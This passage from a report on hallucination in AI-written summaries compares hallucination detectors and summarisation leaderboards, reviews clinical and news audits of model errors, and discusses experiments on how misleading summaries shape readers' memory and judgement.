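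Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors on FaithBench, their collection of difficult summaries. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, and GPT-4 Turbo did best. The researchers counted both "unwanted" and "questionable" content as hallucination, so the detectors had to predict some labels that people disagreed on.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) left out the questionable and benign cases and added three other collections. AggreFact contains summaries by older models such as BART, while RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by more recent ones. They gave each detector either the whole summary or one claim at a time. AlignScore, in the table, is another trained detector that compares claims with chunks of the source.

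| Detector | Unit checked | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | Summary | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| AlignScore, large | Claim | 73.9% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7B | Summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7B | Claim | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
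| GPT-4o | Claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |

Splitting summaries into claims improved the scores of all seven trained detectors on FaithBench by 4 to 14 points. Part of this gain may come from how Bao and colleagues selected the passages, because they ran some of the same detectors on whole summaries to find difficult cases. On the other collections, splitting often made strong detectors worse. A claim taken out of its sentence can lose context, and each extra decision is another chance to make a mistake.

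No detector averaged above 77.4% balanced accuracy with these methods. Suppose a detector with that score is equally good at recognising faulty and sound summaries, and 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination. It would catch 77 of the 100 but also flag about 203 of the 900 sound summaries, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. The judges in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better. Showing a judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article improves its accuracy.

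### Long sources

*LongNovel* tests newer models on much longer texts. The models scored how consistent each summary was with a stretch of a novel. The prompt normally gave the source before the summary, but the researchers also tried the reverse order. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens, summary first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83.0% | Not reported |
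| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 67.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 48.0% | 59.0% |

Most of the models did worse on longer sources, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. The test has only 100 summaries at 100,000 tokens, so differences of a few points there mean little. Putting the summary before the source usually reduced accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did no better than guessing, although Qwen3-8B improved. *LongNovel* suggests that models struggle to connect the summary with a long text that follows it.

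The models found changed numbers and events most often, and errors of time and cause least often. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors of time. A wrong number doesn't appear in the source, whereas a summary can reverse a sequence or a cause using only the source's own facts. For example, the kidney source says urea builds up when the kidneys fail. The sentence "Kidneys fail when urea builds up in the blood" reverses the cause, which adds a claim but no new terms.

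Detectors can also miss a wrong number if it appears elsewhere in the source. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion, while another army of 70,000 has left for a different war. The summary gave him 70,000 soldiers to put down the rebellion, and DeepSeek-v4 rated it perfectly consistent. Models also reported errors that did not exist. For example, GLM-4 proposed replacing "striking Alec with her glove" with the same phrase.

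Checking a summary piece by piece did not reliably help. In one test, a program matched short segments of the summary with the most relevant parts of the novel, and the summary passed only if every segment did. With sources of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 then passed 16% of the sound summaries, down from 98% when it read everything together. GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy rose from 81% to 83%. Requiring every segment to pass makes the result very sensitive to false alarms. If a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound segment, independently of the others, it will flag 64% of sound summaries with 20 segments. HallDetect's scoring rule carries a similar risk.

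Training on *LongNovel*'s own examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 48% to 76%. The researchers produced the training and test errors in the same ways, so the gain may be smaller on errors from other sources.

### Explanations that the source does not contain

Simplification creates a problem that more accurate detectors alone will not solve. The next table shows how two perfect detectors would treat three possible additions to the kidney text. One detector checks only the source, and the other also checks an encyclopaedia.

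| Added sentence | Source only | Source and encyclopaedia | What an editor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body makes urea when it breaks down protein | Flags it | Passes it | Keep it |
| Farmers use urea as fertiliser | Flags it | Passes it | Remove it |
| Urea gives urine its yellow colour | Flags it | Flags it | Remove it |

Neither detector matches the editor on all three sentences. The first would discourage every explanation, and the second would let a model pad its output with true but irrelevant facts.

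Joseph and colleagues tested detectors on FactPICO, their collection of plain-language summaries of medical trials. They left the added explanations for future work because checking them requires outside knowledge. Even on the trials' participants, treatments and results, older detectors' scores correlated weakly with experts' ratings. The best of these had an average rank correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.475 for GPT-4.

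You and Guo then tested five older detectors on FactPICO's added explanations. They took 88 summaries whose additions were all correct and removed the sentences containing them one by one. If a detector accepts correct explanations, its score should stay about the same. Instead, three of the scores rose as You and Guo removed the explanations: QAFactEval's by 6.0%, AlignScore's by 4.9% and SummaC's by 1.9%. The same three scores also rose when they removed false additions from other summaries. A developer who used these scores to improve a model would therefore reward it for leaving out correct explanations as well as false ones.

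Their own detector, PlainQAFact, treats explanations differently. A classifier first decides whether each sentence restates the abstract or explains something. The system then picks key phrases from the sentence, turns them into questions and discards any that the sentence itself can't answer. For a restatement, it looks for the answers in the abstract. For an explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The overall score is

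(average for restatements × number of restatements + average for explanations × number of explanations) / total number of sentences

In the kidney example, the classifier should label the protein sentence as an explanation. A textbook passage on urea could then supply the answer "protein", and the sentence would pass.

PlainQAFact (You and Guo) was tested on human-written medical summaries, on copies into which GPT-4o had inserted errors, and on FareBio, a collection of summaries written by language models. The table gives AUROC.

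| Test | PlainQAFact | QAFactEval | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries and altered copies | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Only the explanations from those summaries | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Summaries written by models (FareBio) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The outside references helped with explanations. In a separate test of PlainQAFact's parts, its AUROC on explanations rose from 0.73 with the abstract alone to 0.81 with both references added. Its lead over QAFactEval on explanations was not statistically significant, and GPT-4o did better on both tests with human-written summaries. GPT-4o had written the errors in those tests, which might have made them easier for it to detect. But GPT-4o still led, by 0.98 to 0.90, when You and Guo used a program to swap medical terms in another set of summaries.

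AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks true explanations above false ones. A detector could score every correct definition poorly and every false one slightly worse, and still have a perfect AUROC. It would need a carefully chosen threshold to avoid rejecting the correct definitions.

The FareBio result is more worrying because models wrote those summaries, but only 33 of them are non-factual, and You and Guo attribute almost half of the mismatches in a sample to faulty labels. PlainQAFact also made real mistakes. One sentence cut off a range of results and left a stray "0", but the system selected "physicians" as the phrase to check and did not check the number. On FactPICO's additions, which models also wrote, AlignScore did best without using an outside reference, although the differences were not statistically significant.

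Outside references can also make a correct explanation look wrong. One summary described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. PlainQAFact generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage about dressing wounds, and produced the answer "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip". The correct description got a low score because the retrieved passage was about the wrong topic.

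PlainQAFact does not test whether added content is relevant. For example, a summary explaining what the kidneys do could include the statement that some skin creams contain urea. That sentence could pass because a medical textbook could support it, even though it would not help anyone understand the kidneys.

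## Hallucination rates of current models on summarisation leaderboards

Hallucination leaderboards rank models by how often a detector flags hallucinations in their outputs for the same set of documents. Vectara runs a widely used leaderboard for summaries and sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents. It also sells the leaderboard's detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks.

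### How Vectara produces a rate

Vectara gives every model the same prompt with each article from a fixed, unpublished collection. The prompt asks for a concise summary no longer than 20% of the original and forbids inference and outside knowledge. The detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary against its article from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way. A summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented if both score below 0.5.

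This is the strict rule for added content, under which even a correct definition counts as a hallucination, so we can learn little about simplification from the rates. A model can also get a low rate by copying sentences from the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge.

Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, so a model could improve its position by declining the hardest articles. To guard against this, Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its launch chart for the current leaderboard included only models that summarised at least 95%. Refusals could still distort the results, because a model on that chart could have declined up to 5% of the articles, which is more than the lowest hallucination rate at launch (3.3%).

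### From 1,000 short articles to 7,700 longer ones

The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Half of them had no more than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer, which gives a summariser few chances to make a mistake. By August 2025, the best models on the leaderboard had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, a difference of about five summaries in 1,000, which is too small to rank the models reliably.

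In late 2025, Vectara replaced the collection with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. The new rates were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These launch results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they don't show how the strongest models of December 2026 compare.

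Vectara attributes the increase to the harder articles. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length, which partly supports this explanation. But the prompt also changed slightly, and the detector probably did too. Tamber and colleagues report that the older leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version of the detector, whereas the new one uses the commercial version. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two on human-labelled news summaries. In every article-length group, the free version caught at most 38% of the hallucinated summaries and the commercial version caught at least 76%. Switching detectors could therefore have doubled the reported rates even with the same models and articles.

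### How detector errors distort a low rate

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound summaries that it passes. In a hypothetical example, a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model hallucinates in 3% of its summaries. Out of 10,000 summaries, 300 contain a hallucination, and the detector flags 240 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,700 sound summaries, or 485. The reported hallucination rate is therefore 725 in 10,000, or 7.25%, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries are sound.

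In general,

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75, which recovers the true rate of 3%.

The same detector would report 9.5% for a model with a true rate of 6%. This model hallucinates twice as often as the first, but its rate on the leaderboard would be only about a third higher. Adding more articles would not correct this, because it would reduce chance variation but not the detector's errors.

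HHEM's specificity must be above 0.95 for at least some models, because the lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, and a detector with a specificity of 0.95 would give a rate of about 5% even for a model that never hallucinated. Vectara's own tests on summaries of meetings give a better idea of HHEM's accuracy. Vectara reports sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which together determine the specificity. The table uses these figures to correct the lowest launch rate and Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

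| Source of the accuracy figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported 3.3% becomes | Reported 13.6% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter meeting transcripts | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| Longer meeting transcripts | 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.9% | 17.2% |

In both cases, the correction widens the gap between the two models. The corrected rates are only illustrations, because HHEM may be more or less accurate on legal and medical articles than on meetings. Its accuracy may also differ between models. If it raises more false alarms about one model's writing style, it could even rank the models in the wrong order.

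### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues, many of whom worked at Vectara, concluded that existing detectors, including HHEM, were not accurate enough. Before a language model judges a summary, their alternative, FaithJudge, gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. These examples show the model which details of the article tend to cause mistakes.

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, was tested on FaithBench, a collection of difficult articles with ten human-labelled summaries each. It was given nine of the labelled summaries and assessed the tenth. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without the human labels, the same model reached at most 69%. It was less reliable on harmless additions, flagging 34 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, so correct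 additions are counted against a model inconsistently.

FaithJudge's ranking was also closer to the human one. When all three FaithBench labels counted as hallucinations, FaithJudge reversed the human annotators' order for 6 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models. Vectara's older leaderboard reversed 16, and a random ranking would reverse about half on average. The comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge, which assessed the same articles as the annotators and had seen most of their labels. Vectara's ranking presumably came from its full set of articles, most of them easier.

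The FaithJudge leaderboard combines news summarisation with answering questions from passages and describing businesses from structured data, so a model's overall hallucination rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall rate in the FaithJudge paper, with hallucinations in 7.6% of its responses.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro responses flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench articles | 18 of 72 | 25% |
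| Summaries of other news articles | 14 of 150 | 9% |
| Descriptions of businesses | 6 of 150 | 4% |
| Answers to questions | 1 of 139 | 0.7% |

The overall figure understates how often models hallucinate when summarising these articles, because the rate for the two summary tasks together is 14%. However, even the sources from outside FaithBench are harder than average, because Tamber and colleagues dropped every source on which none of the earlier models had hallucinated.

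The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model is the judge. In the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini flagged hallucinations in 52 (10%), Gemini 2.0 Flash itself in 31 (6%), and Llama 4 Maverick in 71 (14%). The ranking varied less, as all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models and differed only on which of the other two came first.

FaithJudge is hard to expand because people must first annotate several summaries of each article. Vectara's method needs no new annotation, so it can cover thousands of articles.

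### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that is independent of Vectara. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request written by a person. The tasks include summarising, rewriting and answering questions, and the model must respond using only the document.

A response must pass two checks. First, it must address the request, which stops a model from scoring well with vague answers, such as saying only that a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges". Second, the prompt or document must support every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails the response. Three language models judge each response, and the benchmark averages their verdicts because models tend to favour their own outputs.

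The original judges made many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on about 400 responses, roughly one in seven of which was not fully grounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses missed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

Averaging three judges' scores reduces the influence of any one judge, but a subtle addition still passes if all three miss it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the test with better judges. It reported the results alongside those of FACTS Parametric, a separate test in which models answer factual questions from memory. The table gives the share of responses that passed each test.

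| Model | From a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about two points, so the models in second to fourth place are effectively tied on documents. Google's own models took three of the top four places, but The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as first by March 2026, with 76.2%.

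Subtracting a model's score from 100% gives its failure rate, which may include accurate responses that did not answer the request. Gemini 3 Pro's 31% failure rate is therefore not comparable with its 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard.

### Whether reasoning models do worse

Vectara's results are a common source for the claim that models which reason before answering hallucinate more. The company reported that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning. When it later launched the new leaderboard, it pointed out that several well-known reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%.

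The other leaderboards don't show a consistent pattern for reasoning models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists later results, in which the three lowest hallucination rates all belong to models that can reason: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%). GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning, had a rate of 11.9%. On FACTS Grounding, the OpenAI reasoning model GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, while o3, also an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 9 points lower.

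The models in these comparisons also differ in other ways, but Yuan and Zhang's experiments, which varied only the amount of reasoning, had mixed results too. So the claim describes Vectara's launch results fairly well, but whether a model uses reasoning is a poor predictor of how faithful its summaries will be.

### Rates from tests of memory

Some tests that give models no source text also report a "hallucination rate", but they can define it differently. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions that models must answer from memory. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Vectara divides by all the summaries a model wrote, including those without hallucinations.

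This can make a knowledgeable model look worse than an ignorant one. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 14 / 70 = 20% |

Model A has four times the hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

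In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered 56% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and scored 16 on the test's main index, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 40% of the questions wrong and declined about 4%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 90%, compared with 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard. The two figures are compatible because a model can guess freely when it has nothing to consult and still follow a document fairly closely when given one.

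The FACTS results also show that a memory test is a poor guide to choosing a summariser. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when answering from memory, but the two tied when working from a document.

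## Errors found in real use and their effect on readers

Leaderboards test every model on the same documents and score its unedited output. In real use, the source may be a patient's whole medical record or whatever news pages a search returns, and a professional may correct the output before anyone relies on it. Much of the evidence about real use comes from hospitals, where doctors use models to summarise records and draft discharge summaries.

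### A summariser built into hospital records

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) studied a tool from Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which describes their preprint, the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system. An automatic detector divided 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small facts and flagged 11.79% of the facts as hallucinations.

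The detector flagged about seven of the roughly 60 facts in an average summary. Doctors checked its verdicts on only five other summaries, and agreed with 286 of 295. If the detector was equally accurate on the rest, the true rate would be between about 9% of facts (if all nine disagreements were false alarms) and about 15% (if all nine were missed hallucinations). But five summaries are too few to show that the detector's accuracy holds for hundreds of other patients.

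The detector flagged 11.79% of the tool's clinical facts, but its flags do not separate inventions from distortions or harmless inferences. Yesil Science therefore goes too far in concluding that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight. The tool also used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. A fact missing from those notes may be elsewhere in the record, so the rate depends on how much of the record the detector searched.

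The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of an original and a regenerated version. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the pairs. A doctor who has checked one version therefore can't rely on that check if the tool produces another.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Yesil Science presents this as a sign of distrust, since fewer than half were comfortable. But it also means that almost half would do little to check summaries in which the detector flagged an average of seven facts.

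### How serious the errors are in clinical summaries

Other clinical studies used different units of analysis and reviewers. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians label sentences in model-written notes. At least one of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells software that writes such notes. Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, compared summaries of 100 emergency visits with the doctors' original notes. The medical reference service epocrates describes a pilot in which physicians worked from drafts a model had written overnight.

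| Study | Unit | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence (12,999) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Kornblith and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summary (100) | 42% | 47% |
| epocrates | Probably a summary | 2% | 25% |

The first two hallucination rates are closer than they look, because if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one.

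The pilot's 2% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The pilot counted "factual mistakes" separately, at 20%, and some of those might be hallucinations under another study's definition. A newer model may also have done better than GPT-4. But the physicians in the pilot were doing their normal work, while the reviewers in the emergency study were looking for errors, so the physicians may have noticed fewer. Some of the missing information was not in the model's source, because it concerned events after the overnight draft or results stored outside the clinical notes.

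Asgari and colleagues graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the same grades in a 290-bed Japanese hospital. Ten of the 19 hallucinations there were major, including five of the six fabrications. The numbers are small, but they suggest that fabrications are more dangerous than other kinds of hallucination.

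Kornblith and colleagues' results look more reassuring. The average error scored 0.57 for potential harm on a scale up to 7, and only three errors reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm. The two sets of results are compatible, because many errors that could change a patient's treatment would not cause lasting injury. A low average can also include a few dangerous errors. GPT-4's hallucinations were most common in the section on the plan for the patient, where a false statement may become an instruction.

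Doctors also make mistakes, so the models' errors need to be compared with theirs. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records from DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians for the same 256 poisoning patients. Eight of DeepSeek's records, five of ChatGPT's and two of the physicians' had a high potential for harm. The paper reports a P value of 0.02, but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives about 0.16. A test that accounts for the same patients appearing in all three groups could give a lower value, but 15 potentially harmful records are not much evidence either way. The task also went beyond summarising, since a ward-round record includes decisions about treatment and nursing.

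Models did better in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, where physicians judged one-line summaries without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's summaries higher than physician-written ones for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. A single line leaves little room for additions, so the result may not apply to longer summaries. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, models added information absent from conversations with patients more often than human writers did. These summaries were meant to capture what mattered to the patient personally, which often requires some interpretation.

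Comparing model-written summaries with human-written ones can also mislead if the two have different purposes. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a higher hallucination rate for human-written plain-language summaries of cancer research than for model-written scientific ones. The human writers may simply have added context for lay readers, as Cochrane's writers do.

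### Added content and bad sourcing in the news

Audits of news answers cover many faults besides added content. In a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

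| Fault | Share of answers | Relation to added content |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 45% | Includes missing context and confusion of opinion with fact |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% | Includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% | Includes invented details and outdated information |

The 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate. A correct answer with no link to its source could fail on sourcing without adding anything. But if an answer credits the BBC with a claim the BBC never made, the attribution is added content. Outdated information can be faithful to its source if the assistant relied on an old article.

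At most 20% of answers contained serious inventions that the journalists classed as accuracy problems, and the true share could be much lower. The sourcing and accuracy figures cannot be added together because they overlap. They total 51%, but only 45% of answers had any issue, so at least 6% must have had both problems.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. In their full report, the EBU and BBC attribute most of this to sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other assistants. The results don't show that Gemini invented more facts than its competitors.

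An earlier BBC audit, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), found that 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles had been altered or were not in the article. Quotations provide a cleaner test of added content because a reviewer only has to search for the words. Deciding whether a paraphrase makes a claim slightly stronger takes more judgement.

Both audits used questions about the news to test models that are now old. The assistants had to find suitable articles before restating them, so the results don't measure how well they would summarise an article that a user supplied. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants use their work, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity.

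In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed several iPhone alerts into one produced a summary of BBC News alerts saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had not done so, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The false claim appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had good reason to think it came from the BBC's journalists.

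Apple suspended its AI summaries for news apps in January 2025 after the BBC complained. It later brought them back with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. Readers still have to check the original story themselves, and they have little reason to do so if the summary sounds plausible. A hallucination rate can't be calculated from this case, because the summaries appeared on individual phones and publishers saw only the ones that users showed them.

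### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals have a similar problem when they depend on users to report errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital. In a one-month trial, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, but the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that people report less once a tool becomes routine. A drop in complaints is therefore poor evidence that the tool has improved.

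Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 70 clinicians and reported that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. (Neither percentage is possible with 70 answers, so some people probably skipped the questions.) The survey covered medical uses of models in general. It asked whether clinicians had encountered errors, not how often, so someone who had seen one error in a thousand answers would count the same as someone who saw errors every day. Like any survey, it would also miss errors that misled people without their noticing.

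An audit can estimate how many errors its reviewers missed if two people check the same texts independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so we can reasonably guess that the second reviewer's 15 are half of all the errors, which would make the total 30. The two reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so they would have missed five. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and both reviewers are likely to miss the same plausible additions.

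Results from one audit may not apply elsewhere, because models change and hospitals keep different records and give their tools different instructions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, included 21 sources, but only five were empirical studies or evaluations of models. The reviewers did not combine the results into an overall rate, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

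### What a wrong summary does to memory

An accurate count of errors does not show how they affect readers. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied this effect with video instead of a written source. They used two short animations of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports a study that first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each of its animations five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained 7 to 21 errors. Twelve added material, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians, but omissions were the main problem. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

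The prompt asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which may have encouraged the models to fill space, though it also told them not to speculate or invent facts. A model that misses a collision in a video may have misread the images, which can't happen with a written source, so these error rates don't show how often models make errors when they summarise text.

In the second part of the study, people watched one of the animations, and 24 to 48 hours later they read a summary and took a memory test. The analysis included 328 of them. The researchers edited model-written summaries so that some named the wrong sign, rather than using the models' own mistakes. Participants then chose which of two signs had been at the junction.

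| Summary | Readers who chose the correct sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

If the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, the wrong detail changed the answers of nearly half of the people who would have been right (38.8 out of every 83.6). But the accurate summary may also have reminded some readers of the sign, and the study's main comparison has no group that read nothing. The gap could therefore include help from the accurate summary as well as harm from the misleading one.

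SmarterArticles describes readers as having swapped one piece of the video for the version in the summary, but the result doesn't require this explanation. Some people may have missed the sign in the video and taken it from the summary, which would be reasonable if they trusted the text. With about 160 people in the misleading group, 44.8% is also not clearly different from the 50% that guessing would produce. Readers gave more wrong answers either way, but the explanation matters for preventing them, because someone who has forgotten a detail might be willing to look it up, while someone with a vivid false memory would see no need.

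According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the effect did not depend on whether readers were told that a model had written the summary, how much they trusted AI, or how familiar they were with it. The effect is also much older than language models. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published experiments in which people saw slides of a similar accident and became less accurate after receiving misleading information about the sign.

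The experiment applies to text simplification and summarisation only by analogy. Its participants had seen the event, whereas most people who read a summary have never read the source. These readers have no memory of the source to distort, but they also have nothing to compare the summary with. The experiment also tested the effect of changing a sign, whereas the main fault in the models' summaries was leaving out a collision.

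PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading chatbots increased them more. People who had talked to a misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories. The researchers added the false information deliberately and tested recall straight away, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary mistakes have this effect or how long it lasts.

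### Influence that readers don't notice

People may also underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They said they preferred the reviews, and when the two conflicted they sided with the reviews. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Because these readers were already sceptical, a warning meant to increase scepticism would do little for them.

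A summary can influence readers without misleading them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written one. The headline also gives a hallucination rate of 60%, but that figure comes from asking models questions about the products. The summaries could have persuaded people by changing the emphasis or tone, without any false statements.

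A plain-language summary should help people understand the research better. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 150 crowdworkers in *Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?* The readers rated model-written and human-written medical summaries about equally, but they answered comprehension questions significantly better after reading the human-written ones. Readers can evidently find a summary clear but understand it less well than they could have, so asking patients whether they liked a summary is not enough to test it.

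None of these experiments inserted known false statements into simplified health texts, gave the texts to their intended readers, and counted how many of the statements those readers questioned. Such an experiment would be especially useful because the experiments on memory show that people can absorb a false detail, but not how often a patient would stop to look up a false explanation of a disease. Giving half of the readers the source as well would show how much access to it helps.

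### Whether a human check is enough

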